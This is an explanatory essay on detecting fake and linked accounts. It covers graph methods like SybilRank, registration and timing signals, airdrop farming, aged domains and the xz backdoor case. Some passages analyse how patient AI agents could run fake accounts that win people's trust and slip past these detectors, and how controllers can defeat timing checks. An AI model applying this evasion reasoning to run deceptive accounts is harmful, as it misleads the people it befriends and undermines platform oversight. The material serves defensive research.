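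Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a network admits anyone with five vouchers, an attacker who gets five identities in can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. A platform could act as the trusted authority by checking everyone's passport, but this would be expensive and would exclude some honest people.

### How SybilRank works

Graph methods are a less resource-intensive alternative. They treat accounts as points and friendships as lines, or *edges*, between them. An *attack edge* connects a sybil (a fake account) to a genuine user. A controller can create sybils and link them to one another with almost no effort, but a genuine user has to agree to each attack edge. If few genuine users agree, only a few edges connect the sybils to everyone else, however many sybils there are.

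Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, used this idea to build SybilRank, which ranks accounts by how suspicious they are so that staff know which to check first. It has five steps:

1. Staff inspect a few accounts by hand and choose genuine ones as *trust seeds*, which share a fixed amount of trust.
2. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its connections and receives a share from each of them.
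3. The rounds stop early, after about log *n* of them for a network of *n* accounts.
4. The program divides each account's trust by its number of connections.
5. It ranks the accounts by the result, and staff start checking from the bottom.

If T_i(v) is the trust of account *v* after round *i*, and deg(u) is the number of connections that account *u* has, the update in step 2 is

T_i(v) = Σ T_(i−1)(u) / deg(u)

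where the sum covers every account *u* connected to *v*. With one unit of trust in total, T_i(v) is the probability that someone who starts at a seed and follows random connections is at *v* after *i* steps.

The rounds have to stop early because, if they continued indefinitely, each account's trust would become proportional to its number of connections, and step 4 would give every account the same score. Step 4 is needed because accounts with more connections collect more trust. Without it, a genuine newcomer would look suspicious, and a sybil could improve its rank by befriending hundreds of other sybils.

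### An example with eight accounts

Suppose accounts A, B, C, D and E are genuine. The first four are all friends with each other, and E, who joined recently, is friends with only C and D. X, Y and Z are sybils, also all friends with each other. X has persuaded B to accept a friend request, which creates the only attack edge. A is the seed and starts with 72 units of trust. There are three rounds because there are eight accounts and the base-2 logarithm of eight is three.

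| Account | Connections | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Trust per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (seed) | 3 | 72 | 0 | 18 | 9 | 3.0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 24 | 12 | 14 | 3.5 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 24 | 12 | 18 | 4.5 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 24 | 12 | 18 | 4.5 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 3.0 |
| X (sybil) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Y (sybil) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Z (sybil) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |

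In round 1, A gives 24 units to each of its three friends. In round 2, B divides its 24 units equally among four connections, so X receives 6. Trust can reach the sybils only through the link between B and X, and by round 3 they hold just 7 of the 72 units.

All three sybils score 1, and every genuine account scores at least 3. The division matters most for E, whose 6 units were closer to X's 3 than to C's 18. With many more rounds, all eight accounts would converge on a score of 3.

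### What the guarantee assumes

Cao and colleagues prove that if an attacker makes *g* attack edges at random in a network of *n* accounts, the number of sybils that rank above genuine users is at most a constant multiple of *g* log *n*. Doubling the attack edges doubles this limit, while growth from a million accounts to a billion raises it by only half. The formula has no separate term for the number of sybils, so an attacker gains nothing by creating another million of them without befriending more genuine users.

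The proof assumes that friendships are mutual and the seeds are genuine. It also assumes *fast mixing*, which means that genuine users are so well connected that the position of a random walk among them soon barely depends on where it started. Real networks contain separate communities, which slow mixing, so SybilRank places seeds in each large community. Finally, the proof assumes that attack edges connect to random users. In simulations, SybilRank became less accurate when these edges were concentrated near a seed.

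The most fragile assumption is that there are few attack edges. Cao and colleagues defend it by saying they designed SybilRank for sybils "crafted and maintained at a low cost", which therefore can't befriend many real users. Agents could make it cheap to maintain sybils that befriend many real users.

Two earlier methods rely on the same assumption but don't need a central platform. In *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008), each member decides whether to accept a newcomer by checking if a random route from the newcomer crosses one of its own. The routes follow fixed rules, so all routes that enter through the same attack edge merge, which limits how many sybils can use it. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues) improves the method. In a simulated network of a million honest members, SybilGuard admitted about 2,000 sybils per attack edge and SybilLimit about 10. SybilGuard stopped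 giving any guarantee at about 15,000 attack edges, and SybilLimit at about 100,000.

*An Analysis of Social Network-based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Gummadi and Mislove, 2010) showed that methods for finding fake accounts, or sybils, from their social connections all work by detecting a close-knit community around a trusted account. A genuine community with few outside ties can therefore look like a group of sybils. Honest agents that deal mostly with other agents might also be mistaken for sybils.

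### The same example with more genuine friends

Now suppose the sybils make five more friendships with genuine users, so there are six attack edges instead of one. X is friends with B and C, Y with C and D, and Z with B and D. Nothing else changes, and A again starts with 72 units.

| Account, from most to least trusted | Connections | Trust after round 3 | Trust per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
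| C | 6 | 15.5 | 2.59 |
| D | 6 | 15.5 | 2.59 |
| B | 5 | 11.6 | 2.32 |
| Y (sybil) | 4 | 7.3 | 1.83 |
| X (sybil) | 4 | 7.3 | 1.82 |
| Z (sybil) | 4 | 7.3 | 1.82 |
| A (seed) | 3 | 4.5 | 1.51 |
| E | 2 | 2.9 | 1.47 |

Staff who start from the bottom would now investigate E, the genuine newcomer, before any sybil, since they have already checked A. In such a small graph, the exact order depends on the number of rounds. A fourth round would move A and E to the top and B, C and D to the bottom, but the sybils would still rank above three genuine accounts.

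If the sybils then end their friendships with each other, Y's only connections will be C and D, the same as E's. No method that looks only at the pattern of connections could distinguish Y from E unless someone had already labeled the two accounts. The value of graph methods therefore depends on whether real sybils resemble those in the first version of this example or the last.

### What sybils on Renren looked like

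The best evidence against the graph methods comes from Renren, then the largest social network in China, with 120 million users. The company gave researchers access to its internal records, including when each friendship began. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) first studied 1,000 sybils and 1,000 genuine accounts that volunteers had checked by hand. Users accepted 26% of friend requests from the sybils and 79% of those from genuine users. The researchers used differences like this to build a detector, which led Renren to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months. They then mapped the friendships of these accounts and about 560,000 sybils that Renren had caught by other means since 2008.

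Most of the sybils had no sybil friends. (The paper gives the share as over 70% in one place and 80% in another.) The rest formed 7,094 separate groups, 98% of which had fewer than ten members. Every group had more friendships with genuine users, called attack edges, than friendships between its own members. The largest group was only loosely connected. Its 63,541 sybils had 134,941 friendships with each other and 9,848,881 with genuine users, or 73 attack edges for every internal friendship and about 155 for every sybil.

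Even the links between sybils seem to have been mostly accidental. They were scattered almost randomly through each account's life, whereas links that controllers made deliberately should have come before the approaches to genuine users. Yang and colleagues suggest that the controllers' software searched for popular users to befriend and sometimes picked another sybil that had become popular. That sybil then accepted the request, as sybils nearly always do.

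The study covered only the sybils that Renren caught, and Renren's detection methods may have affected the result. In a longer version of the study, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) explain that the company's older methods included spam thresholds, scans for suspicious words and reports from users. All of these are more likely to catch sybils that contact genuine people. The new detector also looked for accounts whose friends didn't know each other, unlike those in a close-knit group. Closed groups of sybils could therefore have been more common on Renren than the data suggest, but the study still shows that hundreds of thousands of sybils violated the central assumption.

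In *SoK*, a 2013 review, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues simulated a Renren-style attack on a real Facebook friendship graph and measured how often each detection method ranked a random genuine user above a random sybil. Random guessing would score 50%. SybilLimit scored 45%, SybilGuard 44%, and three other methods between 34% and 49%. All five did worse than chance, probably because the sybils had more friends in more places than many genuine users did. The test left out SybilRank, but the method that scored 37% also spreads trust by random walks and divides it by the number of connections.

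### Why SybilRank succeeded on Tuenti

Cao and colleagues reported a very different result from Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. They ran SybilRank on its full friendship graph from August 2011, and staff inspected samples from the bottom of the ranking. All 2,000 of the lowest accounts they checked were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5% of the accounts that users reported were fake. The researchers estimated that checking the 200,000 accounts would take about 570 hours, whereas finding the same number of fakes through user reports would take about 10,300.

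These figures measure precision, so they don't show how many fakes SybilRank missed. Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then about 10%, which Cao and colleagues attribute to fakes with many real users as friends. Tuenti estimated how many fakes it had in total but kept the number confidential.

The results differ from Renren's partly because Tuenti was invitation-only, so a sybil there started with at least one connection, to its inviter, which was often another sybil. The two studies also caught different kinds of account. About 80% of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts on Tuenti had ten friends or fewer, while the sybils in Renren's largest group averaged about 155 genuine friends each. SybilRank finds poorly connected groups, and Renren's methods found accounts that approached many people. The results can both be right, because each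 probably reflects the sybils its method could detect more than sybils in general.

Later results from Tuenti were worse. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) reports that only 43% of the 20,000 accounts SybilRank ranked lowest were fake. By then, Tuenti may have already removed the groups that were easiest to detect, or the remaining sybils may have befriended more real users. With the paper's own method, also called Íntegro, 95% of the lowest 20,000 were fake.

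### Methods that allow for more attack edges

Íntegro starts with *victims*, Boshmaf and colleagues' term for genuine users who accept sybils' requests. A controller can change how its sybils behave but not how victims behave, so the platform can learn to predict from ordinary account details who is likely to be a victim. It then gives all of that person's connections less weight when it spreads trust.

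This can fix the second version of the example. If every connection of B, C and D has a tenth of the normal weight, the sybils go back to the bottom, with about a third of E's score. (This is a simplified version of Íntegro, with perfect predictions.) But the fix depends on the sybils' connections to each other, which keep their full weight. If the sybils drop those connections, all the remaining ones have the same weight, and Y and E are identical again.

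*More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (2025), by Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, identifies genuine accounts through *resistant* users, who reject every request from a sybil. If a resistant user is genuine, anyone whose request they accepted must also be genuine. If that person is also resistant, the same reasoning applies to the requests they accepted. For example, suppose A is genuine and resistant, and accepted requests from B, C and D. All three must be genuine. But E, a friend of C and D, could still be a sybil, because C and D accept requests from sybils.

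The platform can find out which users resist requests from fake accounts by sending them requests from a dummy account. It can't bother everyone with these requests, so the paper selects the users most worth testing. In experiments on real networks with simulated attacks, this information noticeably improved existing detectors. The main weakness is that the dummy account is a stranger, and someone who always rejects strangers may still accept an account that has been helping them with their code for two months.

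Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan also surveyed the field in *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (2025). The survey covers many methods that learn from both known sybils and known genuine users, and some that combine connections with what accounts post. They identify poor data as a major obstacle. Researchers sometimes label accounts that a platform later deleted as fake and the rest as real, although sophisticated fakes can survive for a long time. A model trained on such data would learn to classify the best-hidden sybils as genuine. Lenders create a similar labeling problem when they record bust-out fraud as ordinary bad debt.

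### Do agents that hold real conversations break the assumption?

The survey acknowledges that generative AI can produce convincing photos, profiles and posts. It still describes connections as hard to fake, because the other person decides whether to accept a request. People do make that decision, but they base it partly on what the account has said to them and how long it has been in contact, and an agent can influence both.

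A rule that Alvisi and colleagues discuss makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. Suppose a platform flags every account that has less than a share *T* of its friend requests accepted, and genuine users accept a share *p* of sybils' requests. A sybil can raise its average by sending requests to other sybils, which always accept. For each attack edge, the number of sybil friends it needs to avoid the flag is

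(T − p) / (p(1 − T))

With *T* at 50% and *p* at 10%, a sybil needs eight sybil friends for every genuine one. This forces sybils into the close-knit groups that SybilRank is good at finding, so the two defences support each other. If *p* is 26%, as on Renren, a sybil needs only about two sybil friends for every genuine one. If agents could raise *p* to 50%, they would need none, and the rule would no longer push sybils together. An agent wouldn't have to be as likeable as a real friend to reach 50%, since genuine users on Renren had 79% of their requests accepted.

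There is little direct evidence of how high agents can raise the rate. None of the studies of graph methods described here measured it for agents that talk to people over several months. The closest evidence comes from recorded cases, and it is mixed. The open-source maintainers who merged an undisclosed agent's code within two weeks created a kind of attack edge, if their projects treat merged code as a sign of trust. The iLands agents won over hardly anyone, so writing fluent messages isn't enough.

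Attack edges were cheap even before autonomous agents. Boshmaf and colleagues cite an underground market that sold connections to 1,000 users for $26 or less. Sybils on Renren formed millions of friendships with real users by using simple software and attractive profile photos. Attackers therefore don't need agents to break the assumption that attack edges are scarce on a network where people casually accept strangers.

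Autonomous agents are more likely to outperform simple software where people are careful about whom they connect with. Cao and colleagues suggest that a platform could run SybilRank only on strong relationships, such as people who have placed each other in their close circles. Simple software would struggle to form those relationships, but an agent that remembers someone's children and replies every day for six months might succeed. A platform could respond by counting only connections that are hard for an agent to obtain, such as a verified employer or a meeting in person. This would also lower the scores of many honest users who work remotely or have just arrived.

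A platform that already knows which of its accounts are run by agents could carry out the most useful test. It could compare how often people accept connection requests from those accounts and from older, scripted sybils, and repeat the comparison for accounts that had talked to the person for a day, a month and six months. If acceptance rose steeply with the length of contact, patient agents would be a much greater threat to graph methods than fast ones.

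### When there is only one account

All of these methods look for groups, so they offer very little against a controller who patiently builds up a single account. SybilRank's guarantee doesn't help here, because an account with 20 genuine friends has 20 attack edges, and a limit of some multiple of 20 log *n* sybils doesn't rule out one. The invented maintenance agent would be connected to the maintainers who merged its fixes, and those connections would be the same whether or not its controller meant to abuse them.

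Even a group of fake accounts may not be visible on the friendship graph. Yang and colleagues found in 2014 that fake accounts with no friendships between them still acted together to promote the same spam blogs. Other signals can expose such accounts, including shared devices, the timing of their activity and, as *Friend or Faux* (2020) showed on Facebook, the first few friend requests they send. Comparing devices or timing requires at least two accounts.

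## Finding linked accounts from registration, timing and dormancy

A controller whose fake accounts befriend real people and avoid each other can defeat most methods based on friendships. But a platform also records when and where each account signed up, whom it approached first, what it did and when, and how long it stayed quiet. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan sort detection methods by whether they can work at registration, shortly afterwards, or after a long period of activity. Accounts held for later use may go through a dormant period with almost no activity.

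These records can link accounts when their controller was in a hurry, when the accounts share equipment such as a computer or an internet address, or when they serve the same purpose. The controller can remove the signs of haste just by waiting, but must spend money to give every account separate equipment. A shared purpose is the hardest to hide, since it is usually the reason for having more than one account.

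### At registration

When someone signs up, the platform learns little more than their internet address, device, software version, chosen name and the time. Each detail by itself is weak evidence that accounts are linked. For example, everyone on a university campus may share an address. Patterns across many accounts, such as the nearly even gaps between registrations on MuleRun, are stronger evidence.

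*Five Incidents, One Theme* (2013) examined five campaigns that used Twitter spam to drown out political protest. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes tools for getting around internet censorship, software had generated the usernames in all five. In four, the spam accounts had signed up in blocks close together in time, unlike the genuine accounts. Two campaigns used names made of two words and a number, padded to 15 characters, the most Twitter allowed.

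Such patterns can expose accounts before anyone uses them. Lantern also summarises *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship* (2012), which studied an attack by 25,860 Twitter accounts. Names and registration times linked these accounts to a larger pool. The attack had used only about 3% of that pool, which implies a total of very roughly 900,000 accounts. A manual check of 150 accounts found six (4%) that were innocent. With such a small sample, the true share could be about 1.5% to 8.5%, or 14,000 to 77,000 innocent accounts in the whole pool.

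WeChat, the largest social network in China, checks its new accounts for these patterns every day. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (Yuan, Miao et al., 2019) describes its system, Ianus, which compares pairs of new accounts and connects those that appear to have registered in step or in an unusual way. Fake accounts end up with many more connections than genuine ones, which have few or none. Ianus flagged around 400,000 of every million new accounts, and WeChat's security team checked flags by hand and found that over 96% were correct.

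The precision is high partly because sybils were so common. At exactly 96% precision, Ianus would wrongly flag 16,000 genuine accounts per million sign-ups, or about 2.6% of all genuine accounts if it missed no sybils. If only 1% of new accounts were sybils, the same false-positive rate would produce nearly 26,000 false alarms for every 10,000 sybils caught per million sign-ups, and precision would fall to 28%.

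Ianus also processes each day's sign-ups separately. If it compares accounts only within a day, a controller who registers one account a week will never have two accounts in the same comparison. Comparing a whole year's sign-ups would involve about 133,000 times as many pairs as comparing one day's, although a platform can reduce the work by comparing only accounts that share something, such as an internet address.

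### In the first days

A new account's first friend requests, and whether they are accepted, can help show whether the account is fake. *Friend or Faux* found that 65% of Facebook users were at least 1.5 times as likely to receive a request from one type of account, fake or genuine, as from the other. Over a third were also at least 1.5 times as likely to accept requests from one type as from the other. The paper's algorithm, SybilEdge, uses both differences to judge accounts that are less than a week old or have sent fewer than 50 requests.

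SybilEdge starts with the odds that any newcomer is fake and updates them for each person *j* whom the newcomer approaches:

new odds = old odds × (s_j / g_j) × (a_j / b_j)

Here s_j and g_j are the chances that a fake and a genuine newcomer, respectively, would choose *j*, and a_j and b_j are the corresponding chances that *j* would give each the observed answer.

Suppose 5% of newcomers are fake, so the odds that a given newcomer is fake start at 1 to 19. The newcomer first approaches Ann, whom fakes choose twice as often as genuine newcomers do. Ann accepts 60% of genuine requests and 30% of fake ones, and she rejects this one, so the odds rise by a factor of 2 × (0.7 / 0.4), or 3.5. The newcomer then approaches Ben, who accepts everyone. His acceptance doesn't change the odds, but fakes choose him 1.5 times as often as genuine newcomers do, so the choice of Ben multiplies the odds by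 1.5. Carol, whose history is the same as Ann's, rejects a third request, which multiplies the odds by 3.5 again. The odds are now about 18.4 to 19, so the three requests have raised the probability that the newcomer is fake from 5% to 49%.

This avoids a weakness of random-walk ranking, where befriending someone as undiscriminating as Ben would make a fake account look more trustworthy. Facebook tested SybilEdge on accounts from a single week. Among newcomers who had sent more than 15 requests, SybilEdge ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine user 91% of the time. A version that ignored whom the newcomers had chosen did so 80% of the time. In a separate test on one country's users, the best older graph method never exceeded 77%, and it did no better than guessing for newcomers who had sent more than 45 requests.

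A score of 91% can still mean many false accusations. If the suspicion scores of fake and genuine newcomers followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of the genuine ones would catch about a third of the fakes. With 5% of newcomers fake, about 36% of the flagged accounts would then be genuine. Facebook staff who inspected the actual errors found many "real-but-spammy" users, who had sent many unwanted requests. The paper describes these flags as useful, which may be true for a platform that wants less spam. But they would be false accusations if the users were accused of being secretly controlled by someone else, and an honest agent looking for customers might be flagged in the same way.

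*Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (Breuer, Tingley and colleagues, 2023) presents PreAttacK, the successor to SybilEdge, which judges a new account only by whom it sends friend requests to and who sends requests to it, without waiting for answers. It assumes that new fakes choose people roughly in proportion to the number of requests those people have already received from fakes, and that genuine newcomers follow other genuine users in the same way. PreAttacK scored about 90% after a newcomer had sent and received 20 requests in total. Among new fakes that eventually befriended a real person, the median account needed 29 requests to do so, which means PreAttacK could usually judge an account before then. The test included only accounts that had already passed Facebook's checks at registration.

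Both algorithms can flag a single account because they compare it with earlier fakes instead of the same controller's other accounts. Their scores also don't depend on how quickly an account sends requests, so in principle 20 requests over two years would provide as much evidence as 20 in a day. But both algorithms need data on earlier fakes with the same goal. If the invented maintenance agent approached three maintainers of a little-known library, few known fakes would have approached the same people, and SybilEdge is designed to give little weight to people it has little data on.

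The two tests also used later decisions by Facebook's own classifiers as ground truth. An account that had fooled those classifiers for months would count as genuine, so the scores measure how early Facebook could have reached its eventual decision, and we can learn little from them about accounts it never caught.

### Accounts that behave well at first

WeChat makes it hard for strangers to find people or read their posts, so an account has to make friends before it can do much harm. *On Detecting Growing-Up Behaviors of Malicious Accounts in Privacy-Centric Mobile Social Networks* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) classified over 90% of WeChat's malicious accounts as "growing-up" accounts, which behave like ordinary users for a while before they start spamming or phishing. This fits the economic prediction that restrictions on newcomers lead cheats to build trust first.

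The paper's detector, Muses, links each account to the internet addresses it used, the version of the WeChat app it ran and the kinds of action it took. Without needing labelled examples, it then looks for communities of accounts that share these traits and scores both the communities and their members. Among about 440,000 accounts, Muses found 82% of the growing-up ones, roughly double the share that three earlier methods found, with a precision of 90%.

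Muses therefore shows that shared equipment can be detected even when accounts behave well. However, its data covered only the first week after registration, and an agent could behave well for two years. The first week's records would still be useful then, but only if the platform had kept them.

### Doing the same thing at the same time

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook and Instagram have also used to look for accounts that repeatedly act together. SynchroTrap matches two actions if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The object may be a resource, such as the internet address used to upload a photo, or a target, such as a page that someone likes. Both kinds of object tend to recur because attackers have a limited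 number of machines and their customers often want a certain number of likes by a deadline.

SynchroTrap measures how similar two accounts are with the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of matching actions divided by the number of different actions the two accounts took between them:

similarity = matches / (actions of U + actions of V − matches)

Suppose three accounts follow some of the same five pages during one week, and two actions match if they occur within an hour of each other.

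| Page followed | Account U | Account V | Account W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:05 | Monday 09:40 | Monday 18:00 |
| 2 | Tuesday 14:10 | Tuesday 14:25 | Never |
| 3 | Wednesday 20:00 | Wednesday 20:50 | Wednesday 20:20 |
| 4 | Thursday 11:00 | Friday 11:00 | Never |
| 5 | Never | Saturday 08:00 | Sunday 08:30 |

U and V match on pages 1, 2 and 3, so their similarity is 3 / (4 + 5 − 3), or 0.50. W matches each of the others only on page 3, so its similarity is 0.17 with U and 0.14 with V. With a threshold of 0.4, SynchroTrap would link only U and V.

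If V's controller delayed every action by three hours, V's similarity to U would fall to zero. A platform could respond by ignoring the times and comparing only the pages. U and V would then have a similarity of 0.8, but V and W would have 0.6, and W may be a person with similar interests. The platform could still detect a shared purpose this way, but it would accuse more people who happen to like the same things. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to any trace of behaviour that accounts share, and the same problem arises whenever honest people often share that trace.

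In August 2013, SynchroTrap found about two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security staff checked random samples for each type of activity and confirmed at least 99% of the sampled accounts. Other systems had missed about 1.9 million of the accounts, and SybilRank placed some of them in the middle or near the top of its trust ranking.

Many of the accounts belonged to innocent people, so a correct flag on an account didn't mean that its owner had done anything wrong. In a sample of accounts that had installed rogue apps, 29% were fake, while attackers had taken over 43% with malware and 21% by tricking the owners. Facebook often responded first with a puzzle or a text message to check that the user was genuine. This does an innocent owner little harm, but between 5% and 15% of the flagged accounts passed this check and were caught again.

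SynchroTrap's precision also depends on ignoring small groups. It adds an account to a group if the account resembles just one other member, which could easily include a genuine user, so Facebook discarded groups of fewer than 200 accounts. A controller with 20 carefully maintained accounts would be well below that threshold. Cao, Yang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of accounts that can act on one target undetected, but for a week divided into 168 one-hour windows, the bound is the number of ways to choose 84 of them, or about 2 × 10⁴⁹. The true maximum is lower, and they describe finding it as an open problem.

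### Wallets farmed for giveaways

Blockchain projects often reward early users with an *airdrop*, a giveaway of cryptocurrency tokens. A person can create any number of wallet addresses without giving a name, so some people run many and make transactions from each for months so that each one qualifies as a separate user. This is a form of reputation farming, meaning activity done mainly to look trustworthy. The whole record is public on the blockchain.

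The public record includes every transfer, though not devices or internet addresses. Someone has to fund each wallet and will usually want to collect the tokens afterwards, so wallets that look independent for months may still be linked by their first and last transfers. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) describes a method that combines features of each address with those of nearby addresses in the transaction network. It recommends looking for unusual patterns without labelled examples in short giveaways, and training a model on known sybils in longer ones, where projects have had time to identify some.

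The paper's dataset contains 193,701 addresses, with 23,240 (12%) of them labeled "sybil". A detector that caught 90% of the sybils and flagged 1% of the other 170,461 addresses would wrongly deny tokens to about 1,700 of them, and its precision would be 92%. If it flagged 5% of them, it would wrongly exclude about 8,500, and its precision would fall to 71%.

These are illustrations, and the real number of false accusations is harder to determine. The labels are judgements, so if a project mistook several friends for one person, a model that repeated the mistake would be scored as correct. Honest users can easily look connected. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange may both receive it from the exchange's address, and two who follow the same online guide may make the same transactions in the same order. Appealing is also difficult, because someone with only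 one wallet can't use the blockchain to prove it.

### Accounts that use the same language model

An investigator might also try to link accounts by their writing. Spam programs used to repeat fixed phrases, but a language model can reword every message. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan recommend using AI to look for inconsistencies in model-generated profiles and posts. A model's writing may still have recognisable patterns, such as recurring expressions or a typical way of structuring an answer. However, identifying the model doesn't identify the controller, because millions of honest people use the same few models.

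Suppose a code-hosting site has 100,000 accounts run by agents, 30,000 of which use the same model. Investigators have found one account of a controller who secretly runs ten others, all on that model. A perfect test for the model would narrow the search to just under 30,000 accounts, raising precision from 0.01% to 0.03%. To reach 50%, the investigators would need another trait that all ten accounts had and only about one in 3,000 of the honest accounts shared.

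Such a trait is more likely to come from the controller than from the model. It could be an odd phrase in the agents' instructions that keeps appearing in their messages, or a factual mistake in a notes file that several agents read. The formulaic usernames on MuleRun were a clue of this kind. But a controller can easily change the instructions, and may use different models for different accounts.

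Default timers cause the same problem. If thousands of unrelated agents keep the same one, such as the 30-minute timer in Shapira and colleagues' set-up, they will be active at the same regular intervals. Agents also often run in the same few companies' data centres and use the same browser software, which weakens the evidence Muses takes from shared addresses and app versions. A detector that worked well on people's phones could therefore wrongly group honest agents.

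A fair test of writing style would therefore compare pairs of accounts that share a controller with pairs that don't, while keeping the model, software and task the same. High accuracy at distinguishing AI from human writing, or one model from another, doesn't show that style can identify accounts with the same controller.

### After a long silence

Internet domains, names such as example.com, are a useful comparison for dormant accounts because they also gain a good reputation with age. The security company Palo Alto Networks advises its customers to block new domains for 32 days after registration, which gives attackers a reason to register domains well before they use them. The company's research group, Unit 42, acknowledges that its system for checking new domains misses those registered long before an attack, and suggests checking them again when they start to carry traffic.

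*Strategically Aged Domain Detection* (Liu, Li and Xu, 2021) describes Unit 42's attempt to detect domains that attackers register long before they use them heavily. One example is a domain used to control malware in the SolarWinds attack, which reached thousands of organisations through a software update. The attackers registered it in 2018 and barely used it for two years, and then requests for its address rose about 165-fold. The detector looks for domains that jump from the least active 75% to the most active 5% within a short time, because a new legitimate service usually grows more gradually.

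In September 2021, the detector flagged about 26,000 domains a day. Only 3.8% were known to be malicious, though this was three times the rate among newly registered domains. Another 19% were "suspicious", a category that included domains with hardly any content, and 2% led to material such as pornography or gambling. The remaining 75% fell into none of these groups. Some malicious domains may have been missed, but a sudden burst of traffic alone was poor evidence of an attack, because the domain might belong to a business that had just launched or a small website that had appeared in the news.

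Liu and colleagues also looked for a second pattern. The SolarWinds malware had sent data to many automatically generated addresses within the attackers' domain. Filtering for this pattern reduced the 26,000 domains to about two a day, few enough for a person to investigate. One of the campaigns it found involved the Pegasus spyware, whose controllers had registered two domains in 2019 and activated them in July 2021.

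A burst of activity on a dormant account is similarly ambiguous. The owner may have sold the account, lost it to a hacker or come back from parental leave. The burst is a good reason to check who is using the account, but it doesn't show that the account was left dormant in preparation for later use.

The check also requires old records. *From Concealment to Exposure*, by Avgetidis, Faulkenberry and colleagues, studied the domains of 405 hacking groups, many of them linked to states. On average, attackers had connected a domain to their machines 317 days before anyone published a report on the attack, and by then 73.6% of the machines' addresses no longer had a domain pointing to them. The paper recommends that organisations keep network logs for at least 19 to 25 months. Because the 317 days end at the public report, they include time when the attack was under way and don't measure how long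 attackers waited before using a domain.

A domain can also have a history that its current owner did not create. Some of the SolarWinds domains had belonged to other people, and attackers sometimes point a domain at a reputable company's server while it ages.

Dormancy will probably become a weaker signal as agents make accounts easier to maintain. An account that posts something harmless every few days would never be dormant, and its controller could gradually increase its activity before using it.

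### What a patient controller still reveals

| Signal | What it depends on | Effect of patience |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts or even gaps at sign-up | Haste | Removes it |
| Shared devices and internet addresses | Shared equipment | None, but separate equipment removes it |
| Choice of people to approach | A purpose in common with earlier fakes | None |
| Same actions within an hour | Haste, plus shared equipment or purpose | Removes the timing but not the common target |
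| Transfers between wallets | Shared money and purpose | Delays it |
| Writing style | A shared model or shared instructions | None, but many honest users share the model |
| Burst after a long silence | Haste when the account is used | A gradual increase removes it |

Accounts that have to act on the same target leave a shared record there, however slowly they were built up. A project like Kubeflow requires both a reviewer and an approver, so a controller who wants to add harmful code without persuading any honest person needs an account in each role, and both have to act on the same change. The accounts could have registered years apart on different machines and never exchanged a message, but the project will still have a record of the two approvals.

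Honest colleagues routinely approve each other's changes, so this record would be weak evidence. But the project can use it to choose which accounts to compare, which avoids much of the search through millions of pairs. Before giving either account more power, the project could check whether the two depend on each other's approval unusually often, and ask the hosting site whether they share any equipment.

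A controller with a single account avoids all of these comparisons but may need an honest person's approval to do any damage. The remaining evidence is whom the controller approaches and what it does to win their trust.

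## Detecting farmed reputation in open source and online communities

On many platforms, an account that wins people's trust also gains formal powers. Wikipedia automatically lets an account move pages and edit articles closed to newcomers once it passes a certain age and number of edits, according to its page on user access levels. Discussion sites often use a score, such as Reddit's karma, to decide how freely an account may post. In open source, maintainers decide whom to promote. After repeatedly accepting someone's code, a maintainer may ask them to review other people's code, then let them add their own without approval, and finally let them publish releases.

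Each of these steps replaces some checking of the work with trust in the person, so the best time to look for reputation farming is just before a promotion.

### Two years of useful work on xz

The best-documented case of slow reputation farming involves xz, a free compression program that many Linux systems include. In October 2021, when a volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained xz, an account named Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, submitted a small, harmless improvement. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes what followed.

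| Date | Event | What Jia Tan gained |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | First patch (a proposed change to the code) | A first contact with the project |
| April to June 2022 | Unknown accounts press Collin to share control | The promise of a bigger role |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes directly | Control over the code |
| March 2023 | Google's automatic bug reports start going to Jia Tan | Early warning of problems |
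| January 2024 | The project's website moves | Control over the website |
| February 2024 | Jia Tan adds a backdoor and releases it | Use of the accumulated trust |

The pressure began when someone signing as Jigar Kumar complained that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May a second stranger, Dennis Ens, joined in, and later suggested that Collin hand over part of his work. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. By the end of June he was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Many of the email addresses behind the pressure have never turned up anywhere else, even in leaked data, so they were probably fakes. But *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) found no direct link between the accounts.

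The backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key get into affected computers through OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to a machine remotely. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux systems, when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were using too much processing power. He first suspected an ordinary performance problem. He reported the backdoor on 28 March 2024, about five weeks after its release and nearly two and a half years after Jia Tan's first patch. No one is known to have used the backdoor.

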